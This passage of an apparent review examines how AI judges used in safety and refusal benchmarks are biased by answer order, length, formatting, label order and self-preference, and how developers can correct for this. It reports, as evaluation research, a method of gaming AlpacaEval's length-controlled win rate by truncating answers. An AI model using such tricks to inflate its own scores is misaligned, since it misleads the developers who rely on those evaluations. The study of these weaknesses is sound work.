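If judges favour their own style, this is unlikely to have much effect on plain refusals in single-answer grading, where the two judges in the audit agreed closely. The advantage would come mainly from mixed answers. A judge might class a harmful answer as a refusal because it opens with the judge's own stock refusal phrase, but class the same content as compliance when it opens with another model's phrase. In pairwise judging, the style preference could also determine which of two plain refusals the judge prefers.

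A small change to the apology test would show whether judges favour their own refusal style. A researcher could add each judge's usual refusal sentence, instead of one fixed sentence, to the same set of answers and have every judge compare the versions. A judge favours its own style if it prefers the versions with its own sentence more than the other judges do.

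## The order of answers when one refuses and one complies

In the safety comparisons by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, swapping the order in which the judge saw two answers moved a model's win rate by up to 29 percentage points. They did not report separate results for pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies, and no other study appears to have measured order effects on such pairs, so the likely effect has to be inferred from other comparisons.

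### How order affects a verdict

A judge receives the instructions, the request and both answers as one text, then predicts a verdict such as "A" or "B". Most language models process text from left to right, so the judge can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. The model also encodes each token's position. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites methods that removed position bias by changing these parts of a model, but outside developers can't change them in a closed model.

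The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Shi and colleagues had 15 judges compare answers in both orders on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same winner in both orders for 82% of MT-Bench pairs and favoured neither position, but on DevBench it leaned towards the second answer. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on 57% of MT-Bench pairs and only 23% of DevBench pairs. Random variation can't explain these inconsistencies, because most judges nearly always gave the same verdict when given the same prompt again.

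### Close calls

Like Zheng and colleagues, Shi and colleagues conclude that order matters most when two answers are close in quality. They had no separate measure of quality, so they calculated it from the verdicts:

win rate = [consistent wins + ½ × (ties + reversals)] / number of pairs

quality gap = |win rate − ½|

A reversal is a pair whose winner changes with the order of the answers. Judges were more consistent when the gap between two models, measured as the win rate's distance from 50%, was larger, but part of this link is arithmetic. Each reversal counts as half a win. If a judge reverses itself on 60 of 100 pairs, the win rate must therefore lie between 30% and 70%, and the gap can't exceed 0.20. With 10 reversals, the gap can reach 0.45. A heavily biased judge therefore makes any two models look close, even if one is much better.

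Evidence that doesn't depend on this formula mostly supports the conclusion. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared MT-Bench with JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct verdicts. Across 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench, but they also agreed best with the correct verdicts there, so fewer of those pairs were probably close calls for them.

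How often a judge picks the same answer in both orders also depends on what it is asked to judge. In *FiRE* (2026), a study of translation, GPT-4o picked the same translation in both orders 71.5% of the time when it judged fluency, but only 51.5% when it judged consistency of style.

### Newer judges

Norman and colleagues also measured how far the first answer's share of wins on MT-Bench was from one half, after showing every pair in both orders. These are nine of their 21 judges:

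| Judge | Distance from an even split, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

Several current judges have almost no overall lean, though reversals in opposite directions can cancel out and be hidden in that measure. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning for some models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, so those models may behave differently in normal use. Rerunning a test doesn't expose a lean. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest lean of all, yet its verdicts were almost identical from run to run, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

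A judge that shows little position bias on one task can show much more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a slight bias on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it strongly preferred the second answer when comparing news summaries. Of the 908 pairs that the paper counts as biased, Haiku chose whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in one.

Other recent results vary just as widely. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 25% of verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were inconsistent, compared with 76% from Llama 3 8B. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on one set of long answers. By contrast, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found little effect when judges ranked five answers at once. An answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from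 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its place in the list, and would be 20% if order had no effect.

### Why a refusal might be a close call

A refusal and a compliant answer can be hard to compare, even though they look nothing alike, when the judge has to weigh one quality against another. Suppose the prompt for the café example asks which answer is better overall, considering both helpfulness and safety. The refusal is much safer but much less helpful. If the judge gives the two qualities roughly equal weight, these differences nearly cancel, and the order of the answers can decide the verdict.

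Allowing ties may not help. A judge can easily recognize that two identical texts deserve a tie, but it may be unlikely to rate a refusal and a compliant answer as equal.

Some evidence supports this argument, but it is not an established finding. Seven of the 11 judges tested by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed a larger order effect between different models' answers than between two copies of one answer. GPT-4o had no net preference for either position when comparing copies, but order moved its verdicts by 15 points when the answers differed. The two tests use different measures, so the comparison is rough. In Pasch's data, GPT-4o also called far fewer ties than users did when one answer was an ethical refusal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, makes the related argument that format differences between refusals and compliant answers can distort scores, but it does not measure this effect.

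There is also evidence against an order effect here. Judges with almost no position bias on MT-Bench may have little on refusals, and many judging instructions leave no conflict between helpfulness and refusal. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives its judge separate rules for requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. When a model should refuse, the judge must penalise any compliance, so helpfulness no longer counts against the refusal.

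*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) varied the wording of the judge's prompt instead of the answer order. Changing the wording mostly reordered models of similar safety, while the safest and least safe models kept their ranks. If answer order works the same way, it should have little effect when the criterion clearly separates the two answers.

### A simple model

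The argument can be put into numbers. Let m be the refusal's merit in the eyes of the judge, which is positive if the judge prefers the refusal and zero if it finds the answers equal. Let b be the bonus for coming first. The chance that the judge chooses the refusal is then

P(refusal, shown first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + b)))

P(refusal, shown second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m − b)))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When the refusal comes second, the other answer gets the bonus b, so the formula subtracts b. A judge that favours the second answer has a negative b.

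Suppose that the refusal gains 3 for safety and loses 2.6 for helpfulness, which leaves a merit of 0.4. If the prompt asks only about safety, the merit is 3. With a bonus of 0.8 in both cases, the judge chooses the refusal this often:

| Merit of the refusal | Refusal first | Refusal second | Average of both orders | Without order bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (helpfulness and safety) | 77% | 40% | 58.5% | 60% |
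| 3 (safety only) | 98% | 90% | 94% | 95% |

The bonus is the same in both rows, but the order changes the result by 37 points in the first and 8 in the second. A clear criterion makes the difference between the answers large enough that the judge's bias seldom decides the verdict, though the bias remains.

These invented values are not extreme. With a merit of 0.4 and a bonus of 0.8, the first answer wins about 68% of the time, which is 18 points above an even split and close to the figure for Qwen 3 8B. A bonus of about 0.35 would match GPT-5.4's 8.3 points, and the refusal would then win 68% of the time in the favored position and 51% in the other. Both comparisons are rough, because MT-Bench mixes easy and hard pairs, while this simple model uses one merit value for every pair and allows no ties.

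The merit of 0.4 is also plausible in size. Excluding ties, GPT-4o's verdicts on ethical refusals in Pasch's data correspond to a merit of about −0.5. But that figure is an average over many requests, and a mixture of clear wins and clear losses could also produce it.

### When the template fixes the order

Order distorts results most when a program always puts the same kind of answer in the same place. If a template always shows the refusal first, the judge in the first row of the table will choose it 77% of the time. A developer who didn't know about the bias would conclude that the judge strongly prefers refusals. If the template showed the compliant answer first, the same judge would seem to prefer compliance on the same answers.

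The same mistake can create apparent self-preference. Suppose a script shows the judge's own answer first and a competitor's equally good answer second. With a first-position bonus of 0.8, the judge picks its own answer 69% of the time, although it has no preference for its own writing. If the judge is also the model that refuses, the bonus raises both its apparent self-preference and its apparent preference for refusals, and the win rate alone can't separate these effects.

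Such templates arise easily from the way datasets store pairs. RewardBench, a set of pairs for testing judges, originally listed the answer people preferred first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have had a perfect score. Norman and colleagues therefore randomised the order for each pair. A file of harmful requests that listed the preferred answer first would put the refusal first on every line.

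Answer order can also be unbalanced in less obvious ways. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), Claude-v1's answers appeared second far more often than first in the MT-Bench data, while LLaMA-13B's appeared first more often. Since the judgments slightly favoured the second answer on average, answer order caused part of the difference between the two models' scores.

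The judge's instructions can also favour one position. For harmful requests, the rule in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* is to choose the first assistant if its refusal is clearer and safer, and "otherwise choose Assistant B". The instructions also say to ignore the order, but a judge that follows the rule literally will choose the second answer whenever the two refusals are equally good.

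### What swapping the answers can repair

The easiest remedy is to randomize the order for each pair. Over many pairs, the refusal then comes first about half the time, and its win rate in the example settles near 58.5%. In 200 pairs, the refusal will usually come first in 86 to 114, and an imbalance at either end of that range would shift the win rate by less than three points. But order still decides many individual verdicts, which matters if the developer reads the losing answers to find faults or uses the verdicts to train another model.

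Showing each pair in both orders removes the chance imbalance and reveals which verdicts depend on order, but it requires twice as many judgments. Averaging still leaves a small error, giving 58.5% instead of 60%, because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends and the refusal gains less from the better position than it loses from the worse one. A stronger bias increases this error. With a bonus of 2, the average falls to 54%, which makes the two answers look more equal than the judge would find them without the bias.

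Many researchers follow the 2023 study and count reversals as ties, as *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, applied this rule when GPT-5.1 both wrote and judged the answers. Suppose the judge in the first row of the table always gives the same verdict to the same prompt. Then, out of 100 pairs, the refusal wins in both orders in 40, the compliant answer wins in both orders in 23, and the other 37 are reversals.

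If each reversal counts as half a win, the refusal scores 58.5%, which equals its average across the two orders. If the developer drops the reversals, the refusal scores 40 out of 63, or 63%, which overstates the judge's preference. Scores from different reports are therefore hard to compare unless readers know how the developers counted reversals.

Shi and colleagues point out that counting reversals as ties is useful in practice but doesn't make the judge less biased. In safety tests, a tie can also mislead by suggesting that the two answers are equally safe. In the café example, one answer contains three fake reviews and the other contains none, so a reversal more likely means that the instructions didn't make clear how much safety should count.

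Another approach estimates the order effect and subtracts it, as *BayesJudge* and *DIAL* (2026) do with more elaborate models. In the example, the log-odds of choosing the refusal, log[P / (1 − P)], are 1.2 when it comes first and −0.4 when it comes second. Their midpoint, 0.4, is the refusal's merit, and half their difference, 0.8, is the bonus for coming first. This recovers the correct 60%, but only if the bonus is the same for every pair and the pairs have similar merit. *DIAL* also uses a limited number of human comparisons, because a judge without order bias can still disagree with people.

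Changing how the judge reaches its verdict is less dependable. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judging without written reasoning reduced the most extreme differences between the two orders but increased the average difference in some settings. None of these remedies affects a preference for apologies or for the judge's own style, since those features stay with the answer when its position changes.

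### The order of labels in single-answer grading

A judge that grades one answer at a time doesn't choose between a first and a second answer, but it still has to pick from a list of scores or labels. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treated this as a multiple-choice question and tested six openly available judges on chat answers, stories and summaries. They varied the order of the rubric's five scores so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge that ignored the order would therefore choose each position 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose the five positions almost equally often.

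Refusal tests often use two labels, and five of the six judges were more biased with two options than with five. For Gemma 3 27B, the most biased judge, the published two-option figure corresponds to choosing the option in the favoured position about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. The shorter rubrics used evenly spaced descriptions from the longer one, so the two options were presumably the extremes. Many answers would then have fitted neither, which may have given order more influence.

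The study scored quality, so applying its result to refusals is an inference. Label order should not affect plain refusals, since only one label fits them. It is more likely to matter for partial compliance. Suppose 20 of 200 answers partly comply, and the judge gives 59% of them whichever label is in its preferred place. It will call about 12 of them refusals with one order and 8 with the other, which changes the refusal rate by about two percentage points. The rate would change more for a model that often partly complies than for one that refuses plainly.

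The refusal prompt in *VoiceAgentBench* lists the conditions for a refusal first and those for a non-refusal second. If the judge favours the first option, this order could make the voice assistants look more cautious than they are. If it favours the last, they could look less cautious. The prompt instructs the judge to reason before giving a label, but in the rubric experiments a step-by-step check reduced the bias by only 8%.

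The order of the criteria can also affect the scores. When a judge scored several qualities in one prompt, moving a quality up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 on a five-point scale. If a judge scores helpfulness and safety in the same prompt, the safety score might therefore depend on which is listed first.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference, but giving it two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, cut the bias by about a third. Averaging over different orders also improved agreement with human scores. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten orders gave, while repeating one order ten times gave only 8%. With two labels there are only two orders, so a developer can run both and read the answers whose label changes.

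## The length of answers when refusals are short

A developer can cancel most of the effect of order by showing the judge the same two answers in both positions. Length can't be swapped this way, because it depends on whether the answer refuses or complies. When a judge prefers the café reviews to the refusal, the developer can't tell from that pair alone whether length or content decided the verdict.

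### A taste for long answers in 2023

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had a small open model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt in both orders. It tended to pick the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The preference rose more steeply with length for some prompts than for others.

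The longer posts may simply have been better, so the researchers also used conversations for which people had already chosen the more helpful assistant. They calculated

verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees with people, when people preferred the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees with people, when people preferred the longer answer)

A judge scores 0 if it errs as often when people prefer the longer answer as when they prefer the shorter one. It can score 0 even if it usually picks long answers, because people often prefer them too. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. Saito and colleagues point out that a judge should take length into account, unlike gender or race in other decisions. Only a preference for length beyond that of people counts as bias.

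Some of that excess may come from the instructions. The conversations came from a dataset for training assistants to be both helpful and harmless, but the judges were prompted only to pick the more helpful assistant. If some of the shorter answers that people chose were refusals, GPT-4 would have chosen differently just by following its prompt.

### Padding divides the judges

A year later, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six judges on 500 maths and science questions, each with a good answer and a weaker one. GPT-4o lengthened one answer without improving it. The judges kept their original verdicts in 88% to 98% of cases. They also changed a few verdicts when they saw an unaltered pair again. After subtracting those, padding accounts for about 2 to 11 changed verdicts in 100. The clear difference in quality between the answers probably limited the effect. With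 heavier padding, the verdicts became less stable, as some judges turned against very long answers and others favoured them.

Newer judges show the same split. Soumik (2026), in a paper also called *Judging the Judges*, tested them on 50 pairs. Each pair had an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long, which added elaboration but no new facts, so the right verdict was a tie. The middle column below gives the share of pairs that the longer text won minus the share that the shorter text won. The last column gives the correlation that Norman and colleagues measured between the difference in length and the verdict on ordinary MT-Bench answers.

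| Judge | Net preference for the padded text | Correlation of length with verdict, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Claude's figure is a net difference of six pairs out of 50 and may be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, so family preference may have raised the two Gemini scores, though it can't explain Llama's. (A summary line in the paper still claims that every judge preferred the shorter text. It dates from an earlier calculation that confused the longer answer with the one in first place.)

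Length hardly matters, according to the last column. None of the study's 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had a correlation above 0.011. This is low even for a fair judge, since people often prefer longer answers and a judge that agrees with them should show some correlation. Length may help on some questions and hurt on others, and those effects would cancel out in a single figure. Norman and colleagues limit the result to the one set of judging instructions they used.

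The two columns also measure different situations. As with the added apologies, a slight preference matters more between near-copies than between ordinary answers. *AudioJudge* (2025) found a similar contrast for spoken answers. Every judge preferred the longer of two answers that people had rated as equal, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, because such ties were only about a fifth of the data and the bias favoured no particular model. In a safety test, the bias may favour a particular model. If one model refuses more often than another, its answers are shorter on average, so any preference for longer or shorter answers favours one of the two.

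Reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores, also differ in whether they favour long or short answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model picked the correct maths solution over an incorrect one 83.7% of the time when the correct one was wordy and 49.5% of the time when it was concise. Four newer ones all did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them picked it 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% of the time when it was wordy. A developer therefore can't assume that a new judge is biased towards long answers or against them.

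Two other results from Soumik are relevant to refusals. In 25 further pairs, the judges compared a complete answer with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases, so even those that favor padding can detect missing content. Four of the five also strongly preferred Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, to plain prose with the same content, with net preferences of 0.40 to 0.76. Two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. Since long compliant answers often contain lists and short refusals seldom do, correcting for length alone would not remove this preference.

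### Wordiness and word counts

Some judges are instructed to rate whether an answer is concise. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how people and model judges rate verbosity, defined as unrequested extras such as disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of which rated models from its own developer. Across the 25 models, the judges' average verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words per answer, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

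The judges seem to have relied on length more than people did, but the true difference may be much smaller than 0.87 against 0.44 suggests, because part of the gap is noise in the human ratings. The judges rated all 2,500 answers, while people rated only 300, and the human averages had a reliability of just 0.31 out of 1. Dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31, the standard correction for such noise, gives about 0.79, though this estimate is rough because it rests on 25 models.

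The ratings measure how wordy an answer is, not how good it is, so they don't show whether the judges would prefer longer or shorter answers. They do suggest that refusals would score well on a criterion such as "avoids needless text" mainly because they are short.

### Predicting the verdict at equal length

The best-known correction comes from AlpacaEval, a test that gives each model 805 everyday instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare its answers with those of a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate was easy to manipulate through the prompt. Asking the baseline model to be concise cut its win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 22.9%, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%.

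Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b on x) = logistic( [θₘ − θ_b] + φ × tanh[(Lₘ − L_b) / s] + [ψₘ − ψ_b] × γₓ )

Here m is the model being tested, b is the baseline and x is the instruction. The sum inside the logistic function has three parts:

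- **Model.** θₘ − θ_b is the general advantage of m over the baseline, whatever the instruction or the length.
- **Length.** Lₘ − L_b is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference over all instructions. The function tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, so that extra length matters less and less. The coefficient φ is positive if the judge rewards length.
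- **Instruction.** γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, estimated from all the models on the leaderboard. ψₘ − ψ_b determines how much m gains or loses on such instructions.

At equal length, Lₘ − L_b is zero and so is tanh(0). The length part vanishes, which leaves

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic( [θₘ − θ_b] + [ψₘ − ψ_b] × γₓ )

Suppose that on a typical instruction m's answer is longer than the baseline's by exactly s, that φ is 0.8, and that the other two parts add up to −0.6. The length part is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so m wins about half the time. Without the length part, m would win 35% of the time.

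The correction works well for ordinary chat. With it, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline model scored 41.9% and 51.6%, a much narrower range than before. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

### Why the correction can fail on refusals

The method needs answers of different kinds at similar lengths. In a hypothetical test where refusals are 20 to 80 words long and compliant answers are 200 to 600, every refusal is at least 120 words shorter than every compliant answer, so no pair shows how the judge scores a refusal against a compliant answer of equal length.

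The formula makes the consequence plain. Suppose the tested model always refuses, the baseline always complies, and lengths are spread evenly over both ranges. The standard deviation s is then about 117 words, and tanh lies between −0.77 and −1 for every pair. In seven pairs out of eight it is below −0.93. The length part is thus close to −φ throughout, while the model part is by definition the same for every pair. A regression can't separate two quantities that hardly vary. If the refusing model wins 27% of the comparisons, all of these values fit almost equally well (the instruction part is left out for simplicity):

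| Model part, θₘ − θ_b | Length coefficient, φ | Win rate at the actual lengths | Predicted win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 27% | 73% |

According to the top row, the judge scores refusals lower, and length has no effect. According to the bottom row, it scores refusals higher but short answers lower. Dubois and colleagues add a weak penalty on large values of φ, which pushes the estimate towards the top row. This prevents extreme predictions, but the penalty is chosen in advance and provides no information about 400-word refusals.

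The problem remains when a model refuses only some requests, as most models do. Most of the evidence about φ then comes from pairs of compliant answers, and the formula applies the same φ to refusals. If longer compliant answers win because they contain more detail, the formula predicts that a 50-word refusal would also do better with 350 more words. But the extra words would have to be repetition or some other help, and a judge might react quite differently to each.

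Dubois and colleagues found a related weakness by trying to cheat their own method. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate of the resulting answers was 3.7%. Without the penalty on φ, the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because the short answers lost, the answers of normal length won, and the regression attributed the difference to length. The penalty reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary win rate. A model that briefly refuses most requests and fully answers the few it handles best would produce much the same pattern without any attempt to cheat, and in a general quality test the correction could give it credit for answers it never wrote.

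An older alternative, the length-balanced win rate, averages the model's win rate on instructions where its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate on those where its answer is shorter. This requires enough cases of each kind, and a model that always refuses would have no answers longer than the baseline's. The same cheating trick raised the length-balanced win rate by 40.8 percentage points.

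The correction may also remove a difference that ought to count. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted path from the model to the verdict, and they list as a simplifying assumption that we want to compare answers at equal length. That is often reasonable for two essays on the same subject. In the café example, though, most of the extra length is the fake reviews. A judge of helpfulness should give credit for them and a judge of safety should object to them, so some of the apparent length effect belongs in the verdict either way.

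Adding a refusal term to the regression would not help much. As long as all the short answers are refusals and all the long ones comply, the refusal and length terms carry nearly the same information.

### Length rules in single-answer grading

A judge that sees one answer at a time has no length difference to react to, but length can enter through the classification rule. The keyword program in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* shows how. It checks each answer for 48 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" and "against my guidelines", and then uses these rules:

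| Answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Under 30 characters | Refusal |
| Substantial content and no refusal phrase | Compliance |
| A refusal phrase and more than 200 characters | A model judge decides |

The rules don't cover an answer of 30 to 200 characters that contains a refusal phrase. The café refusal, at 144 characters, is one such answer. The paper's own example of a very short refusal, "Sorry, I can't help with that.", also falls in this range because it is exactly 30 characters long. The program presumably treats such answers as refusals because of the phrase.

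If the program treats "I cannot" in a short answer as a sign of refusal, it would wrongly count the fake review "I cannot recommend this café enough!" as a refusal. The 30-character rule would make a similar mistake if the café owner asked which of two lies customers are more likely to believe. "The second one." fully answers that question, but the program would count it as a refusal because it has only 15 characters.

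The opposite mistake is probably more common. A model may decline without using any of the listed phrases, for example by explaining that fake reviews deceive customers and suggesting an honest appeal for feedback. The program would count this as compliance and not send it to a judge. In the data from Li and colleagues, about one refusal in ten contained no explicit statement that the model was declining.

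The program may also miss refusals in other languages. The audit included thousands of reworded harmful prompts, some of them in Chinese, and one published example is a Chinese answer that the program correctly classed as compliance because it contained no refusal phrase. Unless the program's list of refusal phrases covers Chinese, it would class a refusal in Chinese as compliance too. GPT-4.1's refusal rate fell from 67% on the original prompts to 23% on the reworded ones. Missed refusals would exaggerate that fall, though much of it may be real.

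Lists of refusal phrases can be a poor measure of caution. Contreras counted such phrases in the answers of his 25 models and compared the counts with human ratings of how guarded each model was. The correlation was −0.42, meaning people tended to rate models that used more of these phrases as less guarded, so he discarded the measure. Only four of his 20 prompts were meant to draw out caution, so the list may have picked up few real refusals. It might work better on harmful requests.

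The audit's checks don't establish how often its rules fail. In a small pilot, the keyword program and a model agreed on more than 85% of cases, which still leaves room for many errors. Counting partial answers strictly or leniently changed the consistency scores by at most 0.008, but this tests only the answers labeled "partial", not those the program had misfiled. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the mixed cases. The paper calls it external, but it was one of the four models under test, so it judged some of its own mixed answers, where a preference for its own style could most easily affect the judgment. A second judge, GPT-4o, rechecked only how the audit had classified the models' stated policies, not their answers.

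These errors affect some models more than others. A model that refuses in stock phrases gets full credit, while one that declines in its own words can look more compliant than it is.

### Comparing the remedies

A researcher can write the same refusal in, say, 50, 150 and 400 words and compare each version with the same compliant answer. This measures the effect of length directly, whereas the regression only estimates it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a precedent, AdapAlpaca, which matches the length of the reference answer to that of the answer being tested.

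It is hard to make a refusal longer without changing its quality or content. If the extra words only repeat the point, the judge may be right to mark them down, and if they offer safer help, the content has changed too. A model that writes the longer versions may also introduce a style that some judges favour. It helps to include requests that need only a short compliant answer, such as a one-line review, so that compliant answers overlap in length with ordinary refusals without padding. Both methods test the judge, but they don't correct the scores of models whose refusals are short in practice.

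One option is to compare refusals only with refusals and compliant answers only with compliant answers. Lengths then overlap, which provides suitable data for a correction like that of Dubois and colleagues. But the comparison leaves out the cases where the models differ most. Suppose model A refuses 120 of 200 requests, model B refuses 150, and both refuse the same 100. Both comply with 30, so there are 130 pairs to compare. In the other 70, only one model refused, and a developer needs those cases most to tell which model is safer. Evaluators therefore have to report the refusal rates alongside the comparison, and those rates depend on a classifier that may itself use length.

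Li and colleagues used the rule of asking whether the answer supplies the requested content. This rule doesn't compare a refusal with a longer text, so it suits a test of how often a model complies with harmful requests. The truncated pairs give some reason for confidence in it, since all five judges usually noticed when more than half of an answer was missing. Rewording answers at greater length also had little effect on the safety judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested.

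Length could still cause errors here. A judge might overlook one harmful paragraph in a long, mostly harmless answer, or assume that a long answer must contain what the user wanted. None of these studies measured either error on refusals. The rule also doesn't cover harm or whether a refusal was tactful and justified. Comparing answers within the class is a better way to judge tact and justification.

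## Checking and correcting a test pipeline

Swapping the order of two answers or matching their lengths controls one bias at a time. A developer with a finished score from a one-model pipeline also needs to know how much of that score came from the model writing the test and judging its own answers. Rerunning the test with other models in those roles can show this. The developer can also have people label a sample of the answers and use their labels to correct the judge's mistakes.

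### What a single score contains

One way to write the score of a target T is as a sum of six parts:

score(T) = Q + D + L + w + s + c

- **Q** is the quality of T's answers.
- **D** is the effect of the test's difficulty, positive for an easy test and negative for a hard one.
- **L** is the judge's leniency towards every target, negative for a strict judge.
- **w** is T's bonus for having written the test (generator self-bias).
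- **s** is T's bonus for judging the answers (self-preference).
- **c** is the extra effect when T does both. It is positive if the two biases compound and negative if they overlap.

A one-model run gives only the total score. A score of 86 could belong to a model with a quality of 75 and 11 points from the other parts, or to one with a quality of 86 and no points from them. More test cases would make the total more precise but wouldn't separate quality from the other parts. Scoring other models on the same test removes D and L from the comparison, because they are the same for every target. But T's lead over another model still combines the effect of better answers with the three bonuses.

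### Four runs with an equal peer

To separate the bonuses, the developer needs an outside model and a peer whose answers are about as good as the target's. The target and the outside model each write a test, the target and the peer answer both tests, and the target and the outside model each judge all the answers. The scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Who wrote the test | Who judged the answers | Target's score | Peer's score | Target's lead |
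|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Target | 86 | 74 | 12 |
| Target | Outside model | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Outside model | Target | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| Outside model | Outside model | 75 | 75 | 0 |

The two models are equally good, so the whole 12-point lead in the top row comes from bonuses. Writing the test and judging the answers each add 5 points (5 − 0), and doing both adds another 2 (12 − 5 − 5 + 0).

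The calculation uses leads because raw scores also depend on difficulty and leniency. On the outside test, the target gives itself 79 and the outside judge gives it 75. The target also gives the peer one point less than the outside judge does. This makes it a slightly strict judge, so its judging bonus to itself must be 5 points, rather than the 4 its raw scores suggest.

The two tests in the example are equally hard, which is unlikely in practice. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven judge models on pairs of answers in which one contained a planted error. When a second model created the items, the judges' accuracy changed, but their order stayed similar on four of the study's eight measures, with rank correlations of at least 0.84. GPT-4o, which wrote the original flawed answers, ranked sixth of the seven judges, and the researchers concluded that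 it probably had no advantage. That rank doesn't rule out an advantage, because GPT-4o might have done even worse on items written by another model.

The peer doesn't have to be exactly as good as the target. If it scored 3 points lower in every row, each lead would rise by 3 and the three bonuses would stay the same. A large gap is riskier because an easy test pushes the scores of strong and weak models together near the top of the scale. The gap could then differ between tests, and that difference could look like a writing bonus.

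The outside model must be neither the target nor the peer. If the peer fills the outside role and gets the same bonuses as the target, the four leads become 12, 0, 0 and −12, and the calculation gives 12 points for writing, 12 for judging and nothing for the combination. A sibling of either model could cause a smaller error of the same kind by favoring its own family.

Small tests can't detect bonuses of this size. With 200 cases per test and scores near 75%, each score has a standard error of about 3 points. If all the errors were independent, the standard error would be about 6 points for the writing bonus and about 9 for the combination. Reducing the first to 2.5 points would take about 1,200 cases per test, and reducing the second to 1 point would take about 15,000. The combination probably needs far fewer cases than that, because both judges mark the same answers and much of the error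 cancels.

The full design needs two tests, four sets of answers and eight sets of verdicts. A developer who can't run all of that can at least have an outside model judge the existing answers again. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), GPT-5-mini judged whether models' answers showed social bias, and GPT-5 was one of the targets. As a check, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet judge every model's answers to the questions about sex. The two judges' scores differed little, including on GPT-5's answers, and the differences were roughly symmetric. This is reasonable evidence against a large judging bonus for GPT-5, but such a check can't detect a writing bonus.

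### Correcting a refusal rate for the judge's mistakes

Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so a developer who wants the true refusal rate needs human labels. Let θ be the true rate, q₁ the share of refusals that the judge recognises as refusals, and q₀ the share of other answers that it recognises as not being refusals. The rate that the judge reports is then

p = q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ)

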